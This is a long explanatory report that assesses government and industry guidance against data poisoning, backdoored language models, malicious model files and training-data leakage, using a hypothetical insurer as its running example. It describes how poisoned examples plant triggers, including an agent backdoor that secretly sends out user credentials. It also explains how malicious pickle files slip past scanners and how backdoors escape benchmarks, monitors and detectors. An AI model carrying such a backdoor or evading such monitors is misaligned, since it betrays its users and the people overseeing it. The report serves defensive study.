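As *p* grows, 0.86^p shrinks quickly towards zero, and the size of the dataset hardly matters. On this curve, an attacker needs about 30 poisoned examples for an 80% success rate in a dataset of 1,000, and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. In a dataset of a million, beyond the range the researchers tested, the attacker would need about 35. Many other curves would fit the same results, as the researchers acknowledge, but this one shows how little the insurer would gain from an extra 900,000 letters.

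The agencies' proviso doesn't fix the advice. Most people would call 250 poisoned letters in 100,000 a small number, and in these experiments far fewer were enough for the attack to work. There is probably a number below which the attack fails with or without extra clean data, but an insurer that doesn't know how many poisoned letters it has can't tell whether it is below that number.

### Replications and limits

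In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with a more complicated backdoor, which makes an AI agent secretly send out its user's credentials. They varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately across 161 fine-tuning runs. Again the number of poisoned examples decided the outcome, and their share of the data had no consistent relationship with it. But the backdoor never succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49% of the data, and it succeeded often only with about 1,000 or more.

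The number of poisoned examples an attack needs depends on the behaviour and the training settings, so the insurer shouldn't treat 250 as a universal threshold. In one of the GPT-3.5 experiments, Souly and colleagues raised the number needed from 20 to 90 just by lowering the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. The *SilentCall* runs are a weaker test of whether clean data dilutes the poison, since their clean data varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples.

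*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026), a theoretical paper, offers a possible explanation. In its simplified model with a single artificial neuron, training on poisoned examples creates a detector that responds very strongly to the trigger. If the poisoned share falls tenfold, the attacker can compensate by making the trigger about 1.8 times as strong, compared with about 3.2 times without the detector. Accuracy on clean inputs doesn't suffer. Real language models are far more complicated, and the result doesn't prove that the same thing happens in them.

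Diluting poisoned data with clean data sometimes helps. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) found that this can weaken its attack, but only if the defender has enough trusted data. In *Pick Your Poison* (2026), doubling the clean data defeated an attack when each training step used the whole dataset, but not when each step used a small batch, as is usual in practice.

Clean data can also make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a hidden instruction to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in response to requests that mentioned the name Michael. The lists contained no German, and a copy of the model fine-tuned only on them never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 clean lists, for requests with other names or no name, the copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael.

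They suggest that this happens because the name and the task always appear together in the poisoned data, so the model can't learn which of the two goes with German. Clean examples of the same task without the name teach it to associate German with the name. A similar experiment used a small image classifier, which is closer to the insurer's other model. The classifier was trained on 500 pictures of digits with a white patch in the corner and the wrong label, 7, along with correctly labelled pictures of other digits. Adding 9,000 clean pictures raised the rate at which a patch made the classifier misread those other digits as 7 from 9.8% to 60.5%.

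The insurer's 99,750 clean letters already provide this kind of contrast, and the experiments did not test ratios as high as 400 clean examples per poisoned one. Adding more clean letters might therefore change little either way. The finding matters more for quarantine. If a trial model trained only on a suspicious batch shows nothing wrong, the batch could still create a backdoor once it joins the rest of the data. The insurer should therefore also test a model trained on the combined data.

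The order of training seems to matter more than the proportions of poisoned and clean examples. When Souly and colleagues trained the Llama model on all the poisoned examples first, fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples afterwards almost removed the backdoor. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) also found that later training on clean human preferences deactivated a backdoor introduced during fine-tuning. If the insurer has letters it trusts, it should probably train on them last instead of mixing them in.

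But later training does not reliably remove poisoning either. Hu and colleagues measured the 92.7% success rate after their poisoned models had gone through three further stages of clean training. That experiment used much more poison, 0.1% of a 100-billion-token dataset. At 0.0005%, the lowest rate they tried, the attack still sometimes worked on the largest model. That rate is about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the earlier study's 250 documents.

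### Splitting the data between models

Adding clean data does not reduce the number of poisoned examples, but an ensemble can reduce the number each model is trained on. The insurer would divide its letters into groups, train a separate model on each, and compare their answers to the same new letter. It could have the models vote, as in the AI data security sheet, so that a poisoned minority loses. It could also investigate a model's training data if that model's answers differ markedly from the others', as in the eight-agency guidance.

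Suppose the insurer divides its letters at random into ten groups of 10,000. Each group would contain about 25 poisoned letters, fewer than the attack on GPT-3.5 needed in the German experiment, but on the Llama curve above, the attack would still succeed about 70% of the time. All ten models might have the same backdoor and vote for the same wrong payment. With a hundred groups, each would have two or three poisoned letters and the success rate would fall below 1%, but each model would have only 1,000 letters to learn from.

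Grouping the letters by date or by source may work better. If the fraudsters sent all their letters in the same two months, one or two models would be trained on nearly all the poisoned letters, and the others could outvote them. Grouping by date fails if the fraudsters spread their letters over several years.

Ensembles can also be less effective when their models are fine-tuned. If the insurer starts all ten models from the same downloaded model, they may all inherit a backdoor from it, and the insurer could mistake their agreement for a sign that the output is safe. To reduce this risk, the insurer would need base models from different developers, and even these may have trained on much of the same web text. Neither document offers evidence of how well ensembles stop poisoning. The eight agencies acknowledge that ensembles need more resources and may not be practical for lower-risk uses,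 which probably include a model that only drafts recommendations for a clerk.

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, a second model creates difficult inputs for the model being trained. It might reword a claim letter until the model being trained gives the wrong answer. The developer then adds the reworded letter to the training data with the right answer. After many rounds, the trained model becomes harder to fool with inputs of that kind.

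The eight agencies write that this strengthens a model's resistance both to poisoned data and to attacks after deployment. The claim about attacks after deployment is easier to believe. To remove a backdoor this way, the second model would have to find the trigger or something close to it. Souly and colleagues used a trigger of three Latin words, and a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word sequences. An efficient search wouldn't need to try them all, but it has little to guide it if the model behaves normally until all three words appear together.

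For the insurer, adversarial training would be more useful against claimants who try different wording to get a payment from an unpoisoned model. The AI data security sheet recommends adversarial testing before deployment but doesn't list adversarial training among its measures against poisoning.

### Performance tests and the drift rule

The eight agencies recommend testing a model's performance before use and periodically afterwards, since unexpected results can be a sign of poisoning or drift. Drift is a change over time in the data a model receives, which makes the model less accurate. For example, a new type of electric car might lead to repair bills unlike any in the insurer's old letters.

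According to the AI data security sheet, gradual changes in the inputs or the model's performance are more likely to come from drift, while abrupt, dramatic changes are more likely to come from an attack. The agencies reason that attackers often want to change a model's behaviour quickly and by a lot.

A backdoor may not change any measured score, because the test letters may never contain its trigger. Even if 5 in 10,000 do, the backdoor can change the score by at most 0.05 percentage points, which nobody would notice among ordinary fluctuations.

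In several experiments, backdoors barely changed benchmark scores. Souly and colleagues compared a backdoored model with the original on seven standard benchmarks, and no score changed by more than one percentage point. The largest poisoned models that Hu and colleagues trained averaged 58.5% on general tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. In *SilentCall*, the backdoored versions of the larger model had average scores across 18 benchmarks that ranged from 0.1 points below the original's to 0.6 points above it. The smaller model's average fell by about six points, but a firm that saw only the published model would have had no reason to attribute its score to a backdoor.

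The agent in *SilentCall* behaved normally until the system clock reached a chosen year, so months of good results would not have been evidence that it had no backdoor. The insurer can easily run some of its tests with the clock set to future years, but the attacker could choose many other triggers.

The drift rule also fails in the other direction. The sheet's first example of drift is a data supplier switching from miles to kilometres, which would change the numbers overnight. Poisoning without a trigger can have a small, steady effect. When Graf and colleagues planted comments favouring one company in 0.001% of the training tokens, their smallest model chose that company 3 percentage points more often than a clean one did. If a model retrained every month gradually acquired such a bias, the change would look like drift.

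The agencies say only "more likely", and their rule is still a reasonable way to decide what to investigate first. An abrupt change should be checked quickly because something has probably broken, even if there was no attack. But the insurer shouldn't treat steady scores as evidence that the model has no backdoor, or dismiss a slow change as harmless before finding its cause.

### Monitoring inputs and outputs

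A monitor records the model's inputs and outputs during use and flags anything unusual, so it may catch the trigger when an attacker uses it. The eight-agency guidance mentions outliers in the output as a possible sign of a backdoor. Looking for outliers would catch a model that suddenly produces gibberish. But the insurer's backdoor makes the model recommend a payment, which it does hundreds of times a day, so the output alone looks normal.

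The monitor therefore has to judge whether the output fits the input. The insurer could have a clerk or an unrelated model reassess every large payment and a random sample of other claims. A 5% sample has a 5% chance of catching any one fraudulent claim, but about a 40% chance of catching at least one of ten. The reviewer may well mistake the first fraudulent claim it catches for an ordinary error, so the insurer should search past letters for unusual wording that the disputed claims share.

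Pallakonda and colleagues tested a monitor that follows this principle for AI agents. A small, fast program screens every command the agent tries to run, and a language model then reads the conversation and judges whether the user's request justifies the most suspicious ones. In a test of 10,007 commands, the monitor caught every malicious one and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones, compared with 16.35% for the first program alone.

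But the malicious examples all used the same command, placed in different conversations. The 100% result shows that the monitor reliably recognises this command, and the researchers leave other commands as a separate question. The experiment also supports checking what an agent does instead of what it reports, because in normal operation none of the backdoored agents' replies mentioned the malicious command.

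### Detectors that examine the model

Researchers have also built detectors that look for signs of a backdoor in a finished model, and some have performed well. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares the changes fine-tuning made to a model's weights with those in models known to be clean. *EntropyScan* (2026) examines how a model that takes both pictures and text spreads its attention over a picture.

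| Detector | Tested on | Backdoors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | 50 backdoored and 6 clean language models | All 50 | 2 of the 6 clean models, or none after a correction |
| *EntropyScan* | 96 backdoored and 96 clean models | 97.3% | None |
| Monitor from Pallakonda and colleagues | 10,007 commands from an AI agent | All, but only one type | 1.73% of legitimate commands |

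The weight detector raised two false alarms, both because developers had trained clean models at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes solved the problem in this test, but the insurer often won't know how a stranger on a model hub trained a model, and another unfamiliar training setting may cause a new problem.

The samples of clean models are also small. A detector that flags none of six clean models could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 39%, at the 95% confidence level. If it flags none of 96, the upper limit falls to about 3%. Even at a 3% rate, if one in 1,000 models on a hub has a backdoor, a scan of 1,000 models would flag about 30 clean ones along with the backdoored one.

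Detectors that check each input can also produce many false alarms. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested a detector for diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in blanks instead of writing one word after another. On clean models, the detector wrongly flagged 5.2% to 7.6% of harmless prompts. At that rate, an insurer that received 100,000 harmless letters a year would need someone to read 5,200 to 7,600 flagged letters.

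A high detection rate may apply only to the kinds of backdoor tested. The older method that *EntropyScan* was compared with worked perfectly on one attack and caught nothing on another. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested BEAT, a detector that needs no access to the weights, on six models with a type of backdoor it wasn't designed to detect. BEAT failed because it relies on behavior that this type of backdoor didn't show. An attacker who knows which detector a hub uses can look for a method that it misses.

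### How openly the documents admit the limits

The AI data security sheet is the least consistent. The agencies admit that filtering training data for foundation models is a "best-effort endeavor" for which nobody can yet prescribe precise methods. But a few paragraphs later, they recommend anomaly detection, sanitisation and ensembles against poisoning without warning that these often fail, so someone who read only that list would be too optimistic.

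The eight-agency guidance acknowledges more openly that poisoning can be hard to detect, especially if someone compromised the data at its source, and says that prevention is often more effective than detection. It also says that the effectiveness of security tools "can be hard to verify" and tells users to assess the tools themselves. Few firms could do that for a backdoor detector, since they would need a collection of backdoored models to test it on. The insurer could at least ask a vendor for false-alarm rates on clean models that other people trained, and for results on attacks the vendor didn't use in development.

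The Coalition for Secure AI goes furthest, warning that some advanced backdoor techniques "remain undetectable in standard quality assessments". Its summary of threats accordingly lists provenance, access controls and integrity checks as defences against data poisoning, but not content screening. The insurer's 250 letters would get past all three defences, because their provenance record is perfect, nobody gained unauthorised access, and every hash matches. Screening the content would have a better chance of stopping the attack, because a clerk might notice the same odd phrase in several letters.

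## Checking model files before they are loaded

A backdoor in the weights may escape every test the insurer can run. Malicious code in a model file is easier to deal with, because the insurer can choose formats that don't carry code and check that each file is the one its publisher released. Most of the advice is sound, but parts of it conflict once the insurer changes the model.

### Why opening a model can run code

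While a model is in use, it exists in memory as Python objects. To share it, the developer's program writes these objects to a file, and the user's program reads the file and rebuilds them. Python's built-in tool for this is pickle, and PyTorch's standard save function uses it.

A pickle file is a small program. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how a simple virtual machine inside Python runs the file's instructions one by one. Many of these create numbers and lists, but others import a function by name and call it. Genuine models need such calls, for example to turn stored bytes back into a tensor (a grid of numbers), but the file can name almost any function, including one that runs operating system commands. Malicious code in the file therefore runs during loading, before the model makes any predictions.

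A weights-only format contains no instructions for the loading program to execute. Hugging Face released the best known one, safetensors, in September 2022. Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* that a safetensors file starts with the length of its header. The header comes next and lists each tensor's name and data type, and the rest of the file is numbers. The file can't hold the model's architecture, so the user's software must already define how to arrange the numbers.

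| Format | What loading a file can do |
|---|---|
| Pickle | Import and call almost any Python function |
| TorchScript, H5 | Run code or callbacks stored with the model |
| TensorFlow SavedModel, ONNX | Perform operations that an attacker could abuse in some settings |
| Safetensors | Read numbers and their labels |
| GGUF, common for models on ordinary computers | Read numbers, the tokenizer, the chat template and other metadata |

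The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend non-executable formats wherever possible, but many popular models still come as pickle files. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues examined the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. About 44.9% contained a pickle file and 21% had no other format. The pickle-only repositories were downloaded more than 400 million times a month.

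These figures count files that could carry code, whether or not they contain malicious code. Many of the repositories also offer a safetensors copy, because developers often keep the old file when they convert a model. The insurer can download the safetensors copy and set its software to refuse the old file. If there is none, anyone can ask Hugging Face's conversion tool to make one and propose it to the repository's owner, though Casey and colleagues found that most owners ignore these proposals.

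Safetensors makes only the weights file safe. A model with a new architecture often needs Python code that the user's library doesn't have, so its developer puts that code in the repository. If the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` option, the library downloads the code and runs it with the user's own privileges. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) gives the well-known open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 as an example, and reports custom code in around 45,000 repositories on five hubs. That count includes repositories that only contain a file with one of the names a library looks for, so not all of them need the option.

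The insurer can avoid the problem by choosing a model that its library already supports. If it can't, someone should read the code, and the insurer should keep a copy of the version that person read. Otherwise an attacker who later takes over the developer's account could change the code, and the insurer's programs might download the new version automatically.

### Scanners and restricted loaders

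Hubs scan uploaded models for malicious code. A typical pickle scanner has a list of dangerous functions and flags any file that calls one. This catches careless attackers, but Kellas and colleagues got two malicious models past two leading scanners, one by using functions missing from the lists and the other by calling a listed function indirectly.

Scanners also flag harmless files. Hugging Face's scanner gave a warning for a popular model that finds names in English text. The researchers could establish that it was safe only by checking the model's operations by hand and then reading the source code of the library that made it. Few buyers would do that for every warning, and people who see many false alarms tend to ignore later warnings.

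A restricted loader allows only functions on a short approved list. PyTorch has had one since 2022 and made it the default in version 2.6. It is much harder to evade than a scanner, but it also blocks some harmless models. Of 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories, 219 (15.4%) contained at least one model that it blocked. Those 219 had 79.6 million downloads in one month.

The eight agencies write that safe formats and loading options "rarely have significant downsides". That is true for a developer saving a new model, but too optimistic for a buyer who needs one of those 219. Some library maintainers have responded by switching the restriction off. The library behind the name-finding model does this, so a user who relies on PyTorch's default may have no protection. The insurer should therefore check whether each of its libraries switches the restriction off, as well as which version of PyTorch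 it has.

Kellas and colleagues' tool, PickleBall, tries to avoid this trade-off by analysing a library's source code to work out which functions that library's models need, then blocking all others during loading. In a test on 252 harmless and 84 malicious models, it stopped every malicious one and loaded 79.8% of the harmless ones. Because it refused the other 50 or so harmless models, it isn't yet a complete replacement for a safer format. Some of the malicious models were synthetic, and with only 84 of them, the true miss rate could be as high as 3.5% at the 95% confidence level.

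Checking model files only helps if programmers do it, and loading models without any check seems to be common. Nguyen and colleagues found that 3,757 of their 16,977 flagged models appeared in public code on GitHub, across 5,040 repositories. They looked for recurring patterns in 1,156 Python files that used flagged models, and none of the patterns they found verified where the model came from. Some of the code switched on `trust_remote_code` for a flagged model. Their method kept only the most frequent patterns for each framework, so it could have missed a few developers who do check. It also couldn't detect checks that a company runs outside the code, for example when it first approves a model.

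A company can enforce the checks centrally instead of relying on each programmer. Nathanson, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond*, built a loader that accepts only approved formats and compares each part of a model with a recorded hash. It blocked a file in an unsafe format and another in which the team had changed a single byte. These two staged tests show that the mechanism works, but not how well it would resist someone trying to get round it. The loader is compatible with the eight agencies' recommendation to keep a registry of model versions that the organisation has verified, tested and approved. The insurer could keep its approved files in one internal store and let its programs load models only from there.

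### Signing a model step by step

A hash recorded at download lets the insurer detect later changes to the file, but detecting earlier ones requires a signature from the publisher. A language model is usually a folder that includes several weight files, a configuration file and a tokenizer. If the publisher signed each file separately, an attacker could mix genuine files from different versions, and every signature would still verify.

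The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a format that covers the whole folder with one signature. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format, and CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends it. The process works as follows:

1. The publisher's tool computes a hash of every file in the folder.
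2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list, the manifest, in a standard form.
3. It signs the manifest with the publisher's private key.
4. The publisher uploads the signed manifest next to the model, whose own files stay unchanged.
5. The insurer downloads both and checks that the signer is one it has decided to trust for this model.
6. The insurer's tool verifies the signature, hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the manifest.
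7. If everything matches, the insurer loads the model.

CoSAI recommends that publishers sign a model as early as possible, ideally at the end of training, because an insider could alter it before publication. It also recommends that users verify the model after download and again just before loading it, because it could be altered in between. The insurer's copy may sit on a shared disk for months between the two checks.

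The private key is the weak point of this process, because anyone who steals it can sign malicious models in the publisher's name. Sigstore, a widely used open-source signing system, reduces the risk with short-lived certificates. *Sentry* explains that the signer logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore links the signature to that identity and records it in a public log that verifiers check. The insurer sets its tool to accept only signatures from the expected identity and login provider. An attacker who takes over the account can still sign, but the real owner may notice the signature in the log.

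OMS also works with company certificates, bare keys and certificates that publishers issue to themselves. Anyone can issue themselves a certificate in any name, so the insurer has to get the genuine one through a channel an attacker doesn't control. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells users to download the model, the signature and the certificate from the company's NGC service. An intruder with full control of that service could replace all three. The insurer would do better to download the certificate once, confirm it with NVIDIA through another channel and keep a copy.

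Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes on NGC, and it says it is the first major hub to offer this. NGC marks signed models with a badge, as Google (2023) had suggested hubs do. HiddenLayer, whose staff helped write the specification, reports that Google's Kaggle is also adopting it.

*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full release of the signing tool in April 2025. The package page for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), released that October, still labels the tool "alpha", while the introduction to OMS calls the format "ready for adoption today". A format can be stable while its tool is still immature, so a firm that depends on the tool should test each new version before switching to it.

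The insurer's language model came from Hugging Face, where few developers signed their uploads in 2024, so it may well have no signature. In that case, the insurer can ask the developer for the model files' hashes or look for them on the developer's own website. It should at least record the hashes of the files it downloaded and tested, so that it can reject any that have changed since.

### What a valid signature does not show

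As with datasets, a valid signature on a model doesn't show that the training data was clean or that the signer is honest. The impostor behind the fake Privacy Filter could have signed the repository with their own account. The signature would have verified for anyone who entered that account as the expected signer, and failed only for users who specified OpenAI's identity. CoSAI likewise tells users to decide whether they trust the signer before they check the signature.

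Elsewhere CoSAI overstates what signing can do. It says that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious hub altering a model. That is true only if the publisher signs before uploading and every user verifies the signature, and the GitHub evidence suggests that most developers verify nothing. CoSAI also claims that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability". Signing gives no such immunity, and if a signed model caused harm, the signature would help the victim prove who had released it.

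A signature can cover more than the files, however. CoSAI distinguishes claims about integrity (these are the files), provenance (this process made the model from these inputs) and other properties, such as a test score. For provenance, Google and CoSAI both point to SLSA, the framework for recording how a piece of software was built. Its build levels describe how far a buyer can rely on the record. Applied to the insurer's fine-tuning, they would mean roughly this:

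- **Level 1:** the training script writes down which base model and which letters it used.
- **Level 2:** a hosted training service produces the record and signs it.
- **Level 3:** the service also prevents the person who runs the job from forging the record.

Each level makes it harder to lie about how the model was made, but none would reveal the fraudsters' 250 letters.

### Changing a model after verifying it

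The eight agencies recommend checking a model's hashes and signatures. They also recommend "model refining", their term for pruning (removing some of the weights), compression and fine-tuning. Refining can break up malware hidden in the weights, but it often makes the model perform somewhat worse. It also changes the weights, so the refined model no longer matches the publisher's signature, and the guidance doesn't explain how to do both.

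CoSAI's answer is that whoever changes a model becomes a producer and must sign the result. For the insurer, the order matters:

1. Verify the developer's signature and keep an untouched copy of the original.
2. Record the original's hashes, the tool and its version, the settings, and the hashes of any training data.
3. Make the change and test the new model.
4. Sign the new files together with that record.
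5. Allow the company's programs to load only the newly signed version.

An auditor can then trace the model in use back to the developer's original. CoSAI calls this signature chaining and places it at the second of its three maturity levels. The developer's signature covers only the original, so the auditor has to trust the insurer's account of everything after that.

Some fine-tuning methods leave the original weights unchanged and store the changes in a small separate file called an adapter. If the insurer fine-tuned its model this way, it could still verify the original files against the developer's signature each time it loads them, and sign only the adapter itself. But any malware hidden in the original weights would also stay intact. If the insurer trusts the developer who signed the model, keeping the signature usable is probably worth more than disrupting malware that may not exist.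 An unsigned model from an unknown developer has no signature to preserve, so there is less reason to avoid changing its original weights.

Refining also protects less than the advice suggests. Malware in the weights is only data until a program extracts and runs it, so a safe format and a ban on custom code already remove the easiest ways to start it. Some malicious content is also outside the weights. In two of the models that the Malspark researcher found, the trojan came after the weights, and the chat template gave users a command to launch it. A tool that compresses such a model would probably drop the trojan, because it wouldn't read past the weights. But *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) reports that the usual GGUF tool copies the chat template unchanged. The compressed model would still give users the attacker's command, so someone has to read the template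 as well.

### Models that someone else has converted

A third party often makes the change. For example, the insurer might download a quantized copy of its language model, in which someone has reduced the precision of the weights, to run it on cheaper computers. The developer's signature on the original can't be used to check this copy. The converter could sign the copy, but that would show only who made it. A dishonest converter could insert a backdoor and the signature would still be valid.

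To check that the copy came from the original, the insurer would have to repeat the conversion and get exactly the same file. Liu and Tsai tested whether this is possible for the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, of which 198 contained model files. An outsider could get the original weights and any calibration data for 148 of these, but none of the 198 recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion. Only 19 specified the version of the conversion software, and none specified the compiler, the processor type or the relevant arithmetic setting.

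The arithmetic setting matters because programs can round differently. To calculate *a* × *b* + *c*, some round after the multiplication and again after the addition, while others round only once. This very slight difference is sometimes enough to make the quantization software use a different scale for a block of weights and so write different bytes. A conversion on another machine can therefore fail the hash check even if nobody has tampered with the model.

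The zero reflects gaps in what people record rather than a technical limit. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate eight files from four repositories, all by the same publisher, and succeeded with one when they used only the published information. Once they added the arithmetic setting and the exact precision of each tensor, seven of the eight matched on one type of processor and five on another. A single compiler setting made both types produce identical files in most of their tests, with no measurable loss of quality in the one model they checked. If converters adopted that setting and published a few more details, buyers could verify many of these files.

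Accepting a file that is only close to the expected one would be risky. Liu and Tsai found that random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights could be mistaken for ordinary rounding differences, and that none of their statistical tests detected a targeted change to one part of the model.

For now, the insurer should verify the original and quantize it in-house, which takes far less computing power than training. It should then test the quantized version as well as the original, because an attacker can design weights that behave well at full precision and misbehave only after quantization. Repeating the conversion wouldn't reveal such an attack, since the conversion hasn't been tampered with.

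### Whether anyone can rebuild a model

In ordinary software, a build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code gets exactly the same program. A buyer can then check a program without trusting the person who compiled it. After about a decade of work, more than 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux, are now reproducible, according to Liu and Tsai.

The eight agencies recommend reproducible builds for models too. Developers would release a model's components with build instructions, and users would build the model themselves and check it with a hash. This works only if training gives the same result every time. It usually doesn't, because graphics processors may add numbers in a different order on each run, and each small rounding difference affects later steps.

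Liu and Tsai found this problem in a much simpler process than training. Before quantizing a model, a converter may run it on sample text to measure which weights matter most. They repeated the measurements with the same model, text and software version. None of the 186 sets of measurements exactly matched the published ones, though the typical difference was only about 0.005%. When they quantized the model with their own measurements, 141 of its 335 tensors came out different. Training a language model takes far more arithmetic, so an exact match on different machines is very unlikely unless the developer planned for it.

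Most buyers couldn't rebuild a model themselves, because they would need the training data, which many developers keep secret, and enough computing power to train the model again. Even if the insurer had all the components and could repeat the training perfectly, any poison in the data would produce the same backdoor, and the hash would match. The agencies are right that components are easier to examine than finished weights, but someone would still have to find the poison in them.

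The advice makes more sense for the steps after training. In the one repository where Liu and Tsai tried it, they converted the developer's original files to the format used for quantization and got exactly the published result. For training itself, a signed record of the data, code and settings is more realistic. Under SLSA, the buyer likewise relies on a trustworthy record of the build instead of repeating it.

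### Quantum-resistant signatures

The AI data security sheet recommends quantum-resistant signatures for datasets. With the signature methods in general use today, a large enough quantum computer could work out a private key from its public key and forge signatures. NIST published standards for quantum-resistant methods in August 2024. OMS can cover datasets as well as models, so the insurer might hope to follow this recommendation with one tool.

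A defence contractor that has to follow the sheet closely can't assume that its tool's signatures are quantum-resistant, so it should ask its supplier which signature algorithms the tool supports. Maruseac and colleagues list the kinds of keys and certificates that OMS accepts, and CoSAI compares several signature formats, but neither document mentions quantum resistance. OMS doesn't tie publishers to one kind of key, so its maintainers could probably add a quantum-resistant method without changing the manifest.

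The insurer can wait to adopt a resistant signing method, because a signature is at risk only once someone can forge it. An encrypted message is different, since an attacker can copy it now and decrypt it later. The insurer will probably have replaced its language model before forgery becomes possible. Its archive of claim letters may last for decades, but the insurer can sign the existing manifest again with a resistant method when its tools offer one, as long as it does so before the old method fails.

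## Keeping training data and models confidential

The insurer's claim letters contain names, bank details and descriptions of injuries, so the insurer has to keep them confidential as well as intact. Most of the agencies' advice on confidentiality is ordinary data security, such as access controls and encryption. Those measures don't stop a trained model from revealing information from its training data. Some of the advice also conflicts with the advice on provenance, deletion and inventories.

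### How the letters can leak

A thief may simply copy the files. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners note in the eight-agency guidance that firms often store training data in one place so that training programs can read it efficiently, which makes the store an attractive target. The insurer probably has more copies than it realises, including the original archive, the cleaned and labelled versions, backups, and the logs it keeps to monitor the model. The malicious LiteLLM releases searched for cloud credentials, which a thief could use to download such a store without accessing the model.

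Suppliers may hold copies too. A labelling company may see thousands of letters, and the company that runs the hosted model receives the hard cases. A contract can forbid these suppliers to train on the letters, but it won't stop someone who breaks into their systems. The eight-agency guidance reports several high-profile leaks through third-party services in 2025, and a survey in which most organisations had experienced AI-related data leaks. The guidance gives no percentage, and "AI-related" could cover anything from a clerk who pastes a letter into a chatbot to a break-in at a cloud company, so the survey doesn't help the insurer decide which leak to fix first.

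Letters can also leak through the model's answers. In membership inference, the attacker already has a letter, or a good guess at its text, and wants to know whether the model was trained on it. Models usually predict text from their training data better than similar text that wasn't in it. The attacker measures the fine-tuned model's loss on the letter, compares it with the original open-weight model's loss, and repeats this for similar letters. If fine-tuning lowered the loss much more for this letter than for the others, the model was probably trained on it. An employer could use this to find out that a worker had made an injury claim.

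Extraction recovers the training text itself. The attacker types a likely opening, such as "I am writing about my claim under policy number", and has the model continue it many times. Continuations to which the model assigns unusually high probability may be copies of real letters. Models memorise repeated text more readily, so removing duplicates, which the agencies recommend for other reasons, should also make extraction harder.

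Model inversion is a less settled term. ETSI's standard EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), defines it as inferring sensitive information about the training data from a model's outputs, which also covers the other two attacks. The eight agencies use the term only for learning general patterns in the data, such as which injuries are common among claimants from one town. Buyers who ask a vendor about protection against model inversion should specify which meaning they intend.

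Neither the eight-agency guidance nor the AI data security sheet gives a success rate for any of these attacks, so the insurer would have to measure the risk itself. In a trial run, it could add a few invented letters with random six-digit policy numbers to the training data. It would then give the trained model the text before each number and rank all million possible numbers by the probability the model assigns them. A model that hadn't memorised the number would put it in the top ten about once in 100,000 tries. If several of the invented numbers rank that high, the model can probably leak real ones. Low rankings would be weaker evidence that it can't, because another attack might still work.

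### Stolen weights

The agencies pay little attention to the theft of model weights. The section on models in the eight-agency guidance covers tampering, hidden malware and inputs designed to fool a model, but doesn't list theft as a risk. Elsewhere the agencies advise firms to consider who has access to their "model inventory". The AI data security sheet covers tampering with a model's parameters but not copying them. Sherman says suppliers should guard against weight theft, and ETSI has a general principle on identifying, tracking and protecting assets.

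The insurer should protect its fine-tuned weights as strictly as the letters, because the weights contain whatever the model memorised from them. An attacker with a copy can run membership inference and extraction on their own machine, where they can see exact probabilities and the insurer can't monitor them. The open-weight base model doesn't need to be kept confidential, because anyone can download it. If the insurer fine-tuned it with an adapter, an attacker therefore needs to steal only that one small file.

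### Controls on storage and access

Classification comes first because it determines how strictly the other controls apply. The AI data security sheet recommends sorting data by sensitivity and generally giving an AI system's output the same classification as its input. A one-word recommendation to pay the claim would then get the same protection as the medical letter it was based on. This is cautious, but a model can repeat parts of its input, and checking every answer before lowering its classification would take a lot of work. The rule is harder to apply to monthly totals that the insurer wants to publish.

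Access controls determine which people and programs can read each class of data. The training program needs all the letters, a labeller needs one batch at a time, and a programmer who maintains the claims software may need none. The agencies also recommend a zero trust architecture, in which a system checks every request, even those from inside the network.

The agencies recommend AES-256, a standard cipher that they consider resistant to quantum computers. For data in transit, they recommend TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, with either AES-256 or post-quantum encryption. AES-256 alone may not protect a TLS connection, because the two computers first have to agree on a key, and a large enough quantum computer could break the older ways of doing this. Someone could record traffic today and decrypt it once such a computer exists, when a letter about a chronic illness may still be sensitive.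 The insurer therefore has more reason to ask its suppliers for post-quantum key agreement than for quantum-resistant signatures.

Encryption protects the data on a stolen disk, but not from a thief whose login can decrypt it. The training program normally has to decrypt the letters too, so the agencies recommend secure enclaves, isolated parts of a computer whose memory other programs can't read. Some enclaves also keep out the machine's administrators, so the insurer could rent machines with less need to trust the cloud company's staff. The finished model still contains whatever it has memorised when it is moved out of the enclave.

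### Training on less sensitive data

Masking replaces real details with invented but realistic ones. "Anna Keller of Bremen" might become "Julia Brandt of Kassel". The eight agencies also advise firms to remove data the model doesn't need. To recommend a payment, for example, it probably doesn't need bank details. Free text is hard to anonymise because the story can identify the writer. If a letter describes the bus that hit the only bakery in a village, people there will know who sent it even if the name has been changed.

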